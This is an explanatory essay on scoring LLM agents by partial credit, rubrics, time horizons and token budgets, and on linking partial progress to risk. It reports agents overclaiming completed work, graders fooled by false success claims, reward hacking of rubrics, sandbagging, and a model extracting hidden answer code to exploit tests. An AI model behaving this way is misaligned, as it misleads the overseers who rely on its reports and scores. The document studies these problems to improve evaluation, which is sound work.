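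Weighted checkpoints give some steps more points than others. In one task from *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), an agent has to report a client's net worth. It earns one point for reading the client's assets and debts, one for calculating the correct totals and two for saving the result in a file with the right format.

A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a model applies with some judgement. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a grader for agents that use websites. A model writes the rubric before it sees the run and sets a maximum number of points for each criterion. It then checks the criteria against screenshots. The score is the points earned divided by the points available, leaving out criteria that turn out not to apply, such as "buy ordinary blueberries if the shop has no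 organic ones" when the shop does have organic ones. The grader also records separately whether the user got the result they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it has no password for can earn full points, even though the user gets nothing.

A distance-to-goal score compares the final state with the desired one, whatever steps the agent took. Token edit distance does this for text. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a rough equivalent for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. After each run, programs check the application's files and settings, and the score is the share of checks that pass. Tasks average about seven checks. The number of failed checks shows how many conditions remain unmet, but not how much work each would take.

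### Why points are not probabilities

Suppose a task has 32 steps. Model A always completes 16 and then stops. Model B completes all 32 in half of its runs and fails immediately in the rest. Both average 16 steps, but only model B ever finishes the task.

Published averages combine finished and unfinished tasks in the same way. If an agent completes a share $s$ of tasks and earns average credit $f$ on the others, its average score is

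$$\text{average}=s+(1-s)f$$

The last column of the table uses this formula to work out $f$ from the *OpenComputer* results.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Average credit | Average credit on failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 88.4% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 76.6% | 34% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 32.3% | 59.4% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | 37.0% | 25% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 10.9% | 38.1% | 31% |

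EvoCUA earned slightly more average credit than Gemini, a difference that could be due to chance, but completed a third fewer tasks. A tester who looked only at average credit would have missed Gemini's clear lead in completed tasks. Credit on failed tasks is no better a guide to how many tasks a model completes, since Qwen earned more of it than Claude but completed half as many tasks.

The choice of weights can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that on the net-worth task, agent A always reads the inputs and calculates the totals but never saves the file. Agent B completes every step in 60 percent of its runs and none in the others.

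| | Original weights (1, 1, 2) | Equal weights (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 67% |
| Agent B | 60% | 60% |

Both weightings are reasonable, since the original emphasises the result the client receives and equal weights treat every step alike. If steps have a fixed order, the run that got further scores higher under any set of positive weights, so the reversal here comes from averaging over runs. If the steps can happen in any order, changing the weights can also reverse the ranking of two individual runs.

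Some tests add rules that override the points. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) grades 100 software tasks on weighted criteria. If an agent fails an essential criterion, its score is capped, for example at 60 percent. If it violates a basic condition, such as a requirement to leave the project's own tests unchanged, it scores zero. Eleven runs by Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero under this rule but would otherwise have earned 43 percent on average. Zero is a sensible score for work that a project would have to reject, but it understates what the model can do. A tester looking for early signs of ability should keep the scores both with and without the rule.

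### How well graders agree

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model grader's score as

$$J=r+B+\varepsilon$$

where $r$ is the true quality, $B$ is the grader's bias, for example towards long answers, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Grading many runs averages out the noise but not the bias.

Graders are most accurate when there is little to interpret. *Grading the Grader* (2026) tested a model grader on data-analysis tasks whose answer is a single number. The grader accepted 70 of 72 correct answers and no wrong ones. On 120 *OpenComputer* tasks, programs that inspected the application's state agreed with people about success on 113, while a model that judged the run from screenshots agreed on 95. A screenshot can look right even if the agent typed two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of separate cells.

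People agree less about progress than about completion. Rosset and colleagues had at least two people judge each of 106 runs and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance and one when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.53 to 0.57 for whether the agent achieved the user's goal, but 0.36 to 0.45 for whether it carried out the task well, defined as a rubric score of at least 80 percent. The model grader agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a low standard for judging progress.

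One grader can also be consistently harsher than another. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), a second model regraded 40 chat-based exam attempts. It gave the same grade in 35 percent of cases and came within one grade in 80 percent. The original grader gave the top grade to 20 attempts, and the second gave it to two. These were exams rather than agent tasks, and the original grader worked turn by turn while the second read the whole transcript at once. But a tester who changed graders between two generations of models could mistake such a shift for a change in ability.

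### Confident reports and unexpected routes

A grader that relies on an agent's own account may give credit for work the agent never did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files the models had opened. In 67.9 percent of runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4 percent of those runs, its final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

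Model graders can miss false claims of success even when they see the whole run. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) gave five models records of customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. He measured how often a grader rated a conversation with a false claim of success as more likely to be a failure than one in which the agent had succeeded. Guessing would score 50 percent. The best combination of model and instructions reached 64 percent, and no model exceeded 58 percent with a checklist. The graders also usually rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that falsely claimed success. A new model could therefore appear to improve on such grades just by sounding more confident.

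Advani's graders, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer among the strongest models. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (2026), a model grader generally did detect when an agent's actions contradicted its claims. In one case, an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, and the grader detected that it wasn't.

*ClawEnvKit* (2026) gives the grader a list of the agent's actual actions to prevent credit for imagined ones. But if the request to the grading model fails, the software records a score of 0.5, so an agent that did nothing can receive half marks.

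Like milestone estimates, rubrics can miss progress when an agent takes an unforeseen route. The hacking exercises in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* avoid this problem by having only one solution path. The wealth-management test gives credit for earlier checkpoints if the final result is correct, even when the record contains no sign of them. But an agent that gets most of the way by an unexpected route and then fails still gets little credit, although early warnings depend on detecting that kind of progress.

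Model-written rubrics can also contain requirements that were never part of the task. Rosset and colleagues found that these extra requirements lowered the scores of agents that had done everything the user asked. They also found that one early mistake could lower an agent's score on several later criteria, so they designed their rubrics to penalise each mistake only once.

### Grounded checklists

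Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, try to make model-written checklists more reliable by tying every item to the task and every judgement to evidence. People write a set of general rules once. A model then applies them to each task's instructions and official tests to produce a checklist. Every item must quote the instructions, and the checklist is final before any grading begins. Another model reads the log of a run and answers yes, no or "abstain" for each item. It abstains if the log does not contain enough evidence, and it ignores the agent's own claims. The score is

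$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes}+\text{no}}$$

The score leaves out items on which the grader abstains, so a run with four yeses, one no and three abstentions on an eight-item checklist scores 80 percent. It would score 50 percent if abstentions counted as failures. But a run with one yes and seven abstentions scores 100 percent, so Qin and colleagues also report the share of items that the grader could decide, which would be 63 percent for the first run and 13 percent for the second.

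They report violations separately because many satisfied items can hide one fatal mistake. This measure shows only whether the grader answered no to any item, so a tester who wants the number of violations has to count them from the individual answers.

The checklist was somewhat better than a single overall mark from the same grading model. Given one run that passed the official tests and one that failed, the checklist scored the passing run higher about 69 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the overall mark (counting ties as half). When both were compared on the same runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement just included zero. Five people also compared pairs of runs of the same task, drawn from 96 runs. The checklist matched their preferences in 73 percent of pairs and the overall mark in 61 percent.

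Repeated grading by the same model gave very similar scores, with a reliability of 0.905 on a scale where one is perfect. Scores from a different model had a correlation of only 0.615 with the first model's scores. The grader's verdicts also did not always depend on the evidence. Qin and colleagues took 218 items that the grader had marked as satisfied and replaced the decisive evidence in the log with a wrong value. The grader still marked about 22 percent of them as satisfied.

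The method works poorly when the log contains little information about the result. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the grader abstained on 42 percent of items. In 58 of 74 pairs, each with one successful run and one failed run, both runs got the same score.

Qin and colleagues also compared runs with and without written guidance for the agent. In 879 pairs, both runs failed the official tests, so a pass-fail score would show no difference between them. The checklist score was more than 10 percentage points higher with guidance in 20.9 percent of these pairs and more than 10 points lower in 18.7 percent. But ordinary variation between runs could also produce similar numbers of gains and losses, so the differences may have little to do with the guidance.

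### Models trained on the rubric

When developers use partial credit as a training reward, a model can learn to earn points without doing better work. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Another model graded the answers against a rubric, and at each stage of training the researchers measured the share of newly earned credit that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak grader, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions, while with a stronger grader it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Both graders often gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

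Better grading did not solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. In the medical experiment with the stronger grader, the three reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Training made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

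Removing some of the criteria at random during each training step is a partial defence against gaming. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), this raised the scores given by a stronger grader by up to 3 percent on a medical test and 7 percent on research questions.

This is good evidence that rubric scores can rise while quality falls, but it comes from written answers, not long agent tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model in each setting. Qin and colleagues warn that an agent trained on their checklists could learn to write convincing log entries without doing the work, and they advise against using them as a reward without further study.

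### Models that underperform deliberately

A model can also lower its scores by deliberately underperforming, which is often called sandbagging. Partial credit can expose a crude attempt. If a model completes 31 of 32 steps and omits only the last, it fails a pass-fail test but earns 97 percent of the points. But if it stops at step 12 in every run, both scores match those of a weaker model.

Even careful grading can give an unwilling model and an incapable one the same score. Vrdoljak and colleagues wrote deliberately lazy solutions for 42 of their tasks and required the graders to give these solutions low scores. This is the right way to grade the work, but a low score doesn't show whether the model could have done better.

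The studies of graders offer only indirect evidence of how much this matters. Smyth and colleagues made sure the files in each task were short enough for every model to process, and the agents still left many unopened. A low score can therefore reflect how much work an agent did rather than what it could do. But the researchers made no claim about intent and gave the agents no reason to score badly, so their results do not show how often a model would hide a dangerous ability or whether partial credit would reveal it.

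### Developers who choose the scoring rules

A developer can change an agent's score by changing the scoring weights, without changing the model. Suppose extra safeguards become necessary once an agent scores 60 percent. On the net-worth task, agent A would need them under equal weights, where it scores 67 percent, but not under the original weights, where it scores 50 percent.

The choice of grader, or of how to count success over repeated runs, can change a model's score or its rank. Rosset and colleagues applied different graders to the same runs by Fara-7B, a web agent from Microsoft. Its success rate on one test was 74.6 percent according to the test's own grader, 49.0 percent according to their rubric and 37.9 percent when they asked whether the user's goal had been met. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra,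 but GPT-6 Astra led by 15 to 9 when only tasks solved in all five runs were counted.

Rules about which runs to count have a similar effect. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and repeated runs that reached a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Claude Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 runs had counted as zeros, Opus's average would have fallen from 67.3 to about 64 percent, roughly the same as Astra's 63.7. A tester could reasonably score such runs as zero, though that would be harsh on an agent that ran out of steps near the end.

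These examples show that a developer can influence the result, but they don't show that any developer has abused this. Microsoft's researchers, for instance, adopted a grader that made their own company's agent look worse. Proving manipulation would require knowing which scoring rules a developer tried and rejected, which published results rarely include.

### Remedies and their limits

Checking the state of files, accounts and settings prevents agents from earning credit for work they only describe, but the checking programs can have errors. Wei, Ma and colleagues found errors in 76 of 450 trial tasks and fixed 68 of them. They also excluded 17 tasks because a program could not reliably judge the result, for example whether an arrow in a diagram connected the right boxes. A check of the final state can also miss temporary progress, such as when an agent gains access to an account and then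 loses it.

Freezing the rubric, weights and thresholds before testing stops a developer from adjusting them to fit the results. It also makes graders more consistent. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of biomedical research questions, replacing general quality ratings with a fixed checklist raised the correlation between model graders from 0.35 to 0.82. The test did not measure agreement with human experts, so the graders may agree with each other and still be wrong. A frozen rubric can still omit important criteria, and a model can learn to exploit it.

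Reporting the score of every run, not just the average, would distinguish a model that always stops halfway from one that finishes half the time. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran each model five times on each task and found that the best run could score far above the average. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 46.5 percent across all runs and 66.7 percent when only its best run on each task counted. Five runs will still usually include no success if a model succeeds 1 percent of the time, and if a model underperforms in every run, even its best score will understate its ability.

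Keeping test tasks private makes it less likely that a model learned the answers or the grading criteria in training. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the graders on those tasks are fair. Vrdoljak and colleagues have not yet carried out a planned audit with an independent grader. A model could still deliberately underperform on private tasks, since it may recognise that it is being tested even if it has not seen the task before.

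## Measuring progress without token probabilities

Partial credit requires a grader, while the likelihood of a correct answer comes directly from the model's calculations. But testers often can't use likelihood. Some providers hide the token probabilities, a problem that better access would solve. Better access doesn't help when the model never computes the probability the tester needs, either because it reasons before it answers or because success depends on how a computer system responds to its actions.

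### Hidden probabilities

A language model computes token probabilities whenever it writes, but a provider can withhold them from users. Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, lists log-probabilities as unsupported. According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user could get log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after switching reasoning off. But those numbers describe a weaker set-up than the one people use for hard problems. They also cover only text the model wrote, so a tester can't use them to score a reference answer the model didn't produce.

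Providers can give trusted testers more access. OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, see the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol for a test that METR (2026) published in June. Developers can compute any likelihood for their own models, and anyone can do the same for an open model by downloading its parameters.

### Probabilities that the model never computes

Full access is not enough when a model reasons first. It may reach the same answer $a$ to a question $q$ through many different reasoning texts $z$, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

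$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_z P(z\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,z)$$

For any one reasoning text, the model supplies both factors. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, far too many to add up. A tester can only let the model write $m$ reasoning texts and average the probability of the answer after each one:

$$\widehat{P}(a\mid q)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}P(a\mid q,z_i)$$

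Suppose 1 percent of a model's reasoning texts contain the key idea for solving a problem. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 90 percent after those texts and 0.1 percent after the rest, so the overall probability is about 1 percent. But a tester who samples 50 texts has a 61 percent chance of drawing none that contain the key idea, and would then estimate 0.1 percent. Averaging the log-likelihoods, as testers do for ordinary answers, would give about 0.1 percent even with unlimited samples, because the few texts with the key idea barely change the average of the logarithms.

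Agents add another unknown. The probability of one particular run is

$$P(\text{run})=\prod_t P(\text{action}_t\mid\text{history}_t)\;P(\text{response}_t\mid\text{history}_t,\text{action}_t)$$

where $t$ counts the steps. The model provides the probability of each action, but not the probability that a server crashes or a stolen password still works. The chance of success is the sum over every run that ends well, including runs that nobody has thought of. Testers estimate it by running the agent and counting successes, with the poor resolution that makes rare successes so expensive to find.

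### Time horizons

A time horizon is based on many tasks of different lengths rather than repeated attempts at one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model would succeed with a stated probability. This length indicates the task's difficulty, not the time the model takes, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

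METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR set the lengths of its 228 tasks. Professionals typically made about four attempts at each, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid timing and used an expert's figure. METR then runs each model several times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

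$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $t$ is the human time, and the left side is the log-odds of success. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds by $\beta$.

A model with a 50 percent horizon of 60 minutes is equally likely to succeed or fail at a 60-minute task, so its log-odds of success are zero. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. With $\beta=1$, each halving of task length adds 1 to the log-odds, so the model has an 80 percent chance on tasks of $60/2^{1.39}$, or about 23, minutes. The same curve gives a success rate for any task length.

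| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 23 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 12% |
| 16 hours | 1.8% |

The ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons depends only on the curve's slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found 80 percent horizons about one-fifth as long as 50 percent ones, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6. Both horizons come from the same curve, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that doing better on hard tasks can even lower a model's 80 percent horizon, because it flattens the curve.

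The 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It is useful for early warning mainly because it can rise for years while models still fail all the longest tasks. But individual estimates are rough. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight.

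Equal ratios on the time-horizon scale don't always represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found almost no increase between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the relationship will stay regular for tasks longer than those in the current suite.

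A horizon also averages over tasks that vary widely in how difficult a model finds them. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A predicted success rate of 2 percent on long tasks could mean that a model reliably solves one in fifty of them and fails the rest.

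The curve doesn't show how far a model gets before it fails. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that, with a gap as wide as METR's fivefold one, the same curve is compatible with a risk of failure per minute that stays constant, rises or falls during a task, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps. Performance on a short task can therefore differ from performance on the start of a longer one, and a tester can't work out milestone success rates from a horizon.

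Cheating makes the estimates even less certain. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to exploit the tests, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected these attempts more often in Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

METR regards measurements of time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it used until mid-2026. Its November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A rising time horizon on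 tasks that a program can check is therefore weak evidence of progress on work that needs judgement.

### A cyber trend that changed within months

AISI uses the same method for cyber tasks such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website, but reports the 80 percent horizon. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Under this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

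In November 2025, AISI estimated that the leading models' cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Growing from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 39 months at the slower rate and 23 at the faster one.

In May 2026, about eight months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, AISI reported that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. The suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them in every attempt.

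The six tasks are too few to show how far the horizon rose. If a model solves six randomly chosen long tasks, its success rate across all similar tasks could still be as low as 61 percent (the 95 percent lower confidence bound), well below the 80 percent that the horizon requires. AISI also relied on expert estimates instead of timed attempts for nearly two-thirds of the suite. It says it is unclear whether the two models belong to a new, faster trend.

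The next two models departed from the February trend, although the estimate had seemed fairly stable. Leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI's calculation from METR's software results gave a similar 4.2 months. These checks measure how well a trend fits past models, and AISI itself describes the curve as a summary of past results, not a prediction. A tester who uses such a trend to estimate lead time should allow for revisions at least as large as this one.

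Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons, but the limit also means that the horizons understate what the models can do.

### Score as a function of spending

Testers can report how the score changes with the resources used, instead of choosing one limit. In a July 2026 note on measures of ability, METR writes an agent's score as $s_A(x)$ and a person's as $s_H(x)$, where $x$ is money, tokens or time. The table gives an invented example for a task with a graded score, such as speeding up a program.

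| Spending | Agent's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 | 0 |
| $100 | 35 | 10 |
| $1,000 | 45 | 40 |
| $10,000 | 50 | 80 |

If passing means matching the human's best score of 80, the agent fails at every budget. METR describes two measures that still show its progress. A continuous time horizon is the amount a human would need to spend to match the agent's score at a chosen budget $x$, or $s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))$. At $100 the agent scores 35, which a human would need about $680 to reach if scores rise evenly with the logarithm of spending. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent scores at least as high as a human who spends the same amount, here about $1,400. Both measures can rise when the agent improves slightly.

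The continuous version makes better use of each run than a pass-fail comparison, but it requires the human curve, which can be hard to measure. The expenditure horizon has no finite value once the agent outperforms humans at every budget. Neither measure helps much if the underlying score is pass-fail, because the human curve then resembles a single step.

For pass-fail tasks, testers can plot the share of runs that have succeeded within a given number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) does this for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The table gives the average gain on four of the benchmarks from raising the token limit above the usual range.

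| Benchmark | Usual limit | Raised limit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On TerminalBench and a set of 71 cyber tasks, every model was still improving at the highest limit, so the final scores are not the highest the models could reach.

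*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's earlier work with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, and at that rate the success rate would reach zero at about 1 million tokens. A tester limited to that budget could see almost no success from a model that a well-funded attacker could use effectively.

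Finding late successes is affordable for tasks of this size, since an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10. Irregular proposes reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 a run and a 30 percent success rate, each success costs about $33. This figure falls as larger budgets produce more successes, then rises when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that still fail.

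A curve of success against token use can give early warning if models first succeed by using very many tokens and later need few. McFadyen and colleagues offer only partial support for this pattern. In their task-by-task analysis, newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on five. They used significantly fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve in only four of the benchmarks. The next generation of models may therefore reliably solve a task that now takes many tokens without using far fewer.

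The curves also depend on the feedback a model gets during a run. When the researchers told models whether each submitted answer was right, repeated submissions added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 without that feedback. The larger gain is more relevant to an attacker who can check each result, and the smaller to one who can't.

### General ability scores

A model may fail every attempt at a dangerous task while its results on other tests improve. General ability scores combine those other results into one number. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared two such scores for forecasting. The first, PC-1, is a combination of benchmark scores, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They cite earlier research in which PC-1 accounted for about 80 percent of that variation. The second is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website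 where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

Their method uses the same two steps as the forecasts from loss, but with a general score in place of loss. First, a straight line predicts the leading models' score from their release date or training compute. Then a sigmoid converts that score into a benchmark result. The researchers tested the method on 38 models and six question-answering benchmarks by fitting it to older models and predicting newer ones. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) for the leading models, in percentage points.

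| Route to the benchmark result | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was the best predictor, perhaps because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. But some of the test periods covered only two months, so they provide little evidence about longer forecasts.

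They then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast performance on three agent benchmarks in January 2026. They made one forecast assuming a simple agent set-up and another assuming the best publicly available elicitation.

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research, where 1 matches an expert) | 0.73 | No forecast |

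The two columns differ because elicitation varies widely among existing systems. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-Bench Verified in the researchers' simple set-up and 62 percent in the best public one.

The software forecast was on course in August 2025. A comment in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, puts the best SWE-bench score then at about 75 percent. Tracing the forecast's curve back from January 2026 gives roughly 75 to 80 percent for August. According to the same comment, the scenario *AI 2027* had required 85 percent by the end of that month. This checks only one benchmark partway through the forecast period and does not test the January figure, the simple set-up or the cybersecurity forecast.

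The RE-Bench forecast would be hard to prove wrong because its 95 percent interval for matching an expert ran from August 2025 to May 2033, with a central estimate of December 2026. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts could be too low because they did not account for models that use much more compute while reasoning.

Another general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, jointly estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models. It can show a change in how quickly a company's models are improving. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before. But the scale has no natural unit, so a claim that the pace has doubled assumes that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in ability.

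A high general score is also a poor predictor of how well a model does a particular kind of work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

### When no run succeeds

Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a particular short answer and its successor has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. If each makes a thousand attempts, both will probably fail every time. If neither model reasons before answering, a tester with access to token probabilities can detect the hundredfold improvement with one calculation per model, which none of the substitutes for token probabilities allow.

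| Substitute | What it loses compared with likelihood | What it gives when every run of the target task fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The ability to tell very small probabilities apart | An upper bound on the success rate |
| Time horizon | Information about the individual task | A prediction based on shorter tasks |
| Score against spending | Any signal below the first success, unless the task has partial credit | A flat line at zero, with no finite cost per success |
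| General ability score | Any direct connection to the task | A score that can still rise, with no known level at which success begins |

The general score keeps changing even when the other measures are all at zero. As with loss, though, a forecaster needs some successes to relate the score to the target.

A time horizon gives a number even for a task that no model has completed, if the suite includes tasks easy enough for the model being tested to solve. METR could estimate a horizon of seconds for GPT-2 because its tasks span roughly a 10,000-fold range of lengths. A dangerous task may not have a series of shorter versions that require the same skills.

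Even with a good series, the prediction for the longest tasks depends heavily on how quickly the log-odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If they fall by 1 per doubling of task length, the model with a 60-minute horizon has a predicted success rate of 1.8 percent on a 16-hour task. The prediction is 3.9 percent if they fall by 0.8 per doubling, and 0.25 percent if they fall by 1.5. The three curves agree at 60 minutes, and six failures on the 16-hour task would not distinguish them, because even at a 1.8 percent success rate, six attempts would all fail about 90 percent of the time.

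## When partial progress toward harm is itself a sign of risk

Whether partial progress on a dangerous task makes harm more likely depends on how the task is structured and on who might use the model. A model that scores 80 percent may be unable to do any damage, or may already be able to do most of the damage that a fully successful model could.

### From completed steps to risk

A tester who sees a model complete part of a harmful task and concludes that risk has risen relies on three premises:

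- **The completed steps are needed.** Attackers cannot cause the harm without them.
- **The missing steps are attainable.** They are feasible in practice, not just in principle.
- **Someone or something can supply them.** The attacker has the skills, or can get them from an accomplice, other software or a later model.

In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) proposes that AI companies tie their safeguards to "precursory capabilities", the skills a model must have before it can cause a particular harm. Companies could then act before a model can cause that harm. Pistillo acknowledges that experts may disagree about which skills count as precursory, and that the list of them would need frequent updates.

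A skill can also be necessary without being a useful warning. Planning a cyberattack requires the ability to read, but illiteracy rarely stops people from attempting one. An AI completing a step is evidence of higher risk only if attackers would have struggled with that step without AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures the risk from AI as the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it.

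A missing step may be easier to achieve than it looks if there are several ways to do it. As with pass@k, an attacker who can try three independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, has a 27 percent chance that at least one works. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating such a step as if it had only one route understates the risk.

Ordinary software can sometimes supply what a model lacks. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on cyberattacks, and only one could carry out a whole attack. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th, but according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, it rivalled the top model once the testers added a program that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task.

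### Three tasks with the same score

Suppose a task has five equally weighted steps, and a model always completes the first four and never the fifth. Its partial-credit score is 80 percent. Completing the whole task would cause 100 units of harm.

If a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, only the finished result does damage. A model that always completes four of five steps but always fails the other causes no harm working alone, because its chance of finishing is $1\times1\times1\times1\times0=0$.

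If the task is additive, each part does damage by itself, as with five fraudulent payments of equal size. The model then causes 80 units of harm, and the score measures the damage accurately.

In a human-completed task, the steps again form a chain, but a person attempts the step the model can't do, so the expected harm depends on that person's skill. The table compares two people who each have a 50 percent chance of passing each of the first four steps without the model's help, but have different chances of passing the last.

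| Task | Expected harm without the model | Expected harm with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, model alone | 0 | 0 |
| Additive, model alone | 0 | 80 |
| Human-completed, 50% chance at the last step | 3.1 | 50 |
| Human-completed, 1% chance at the last step | 0.06 | 1 |

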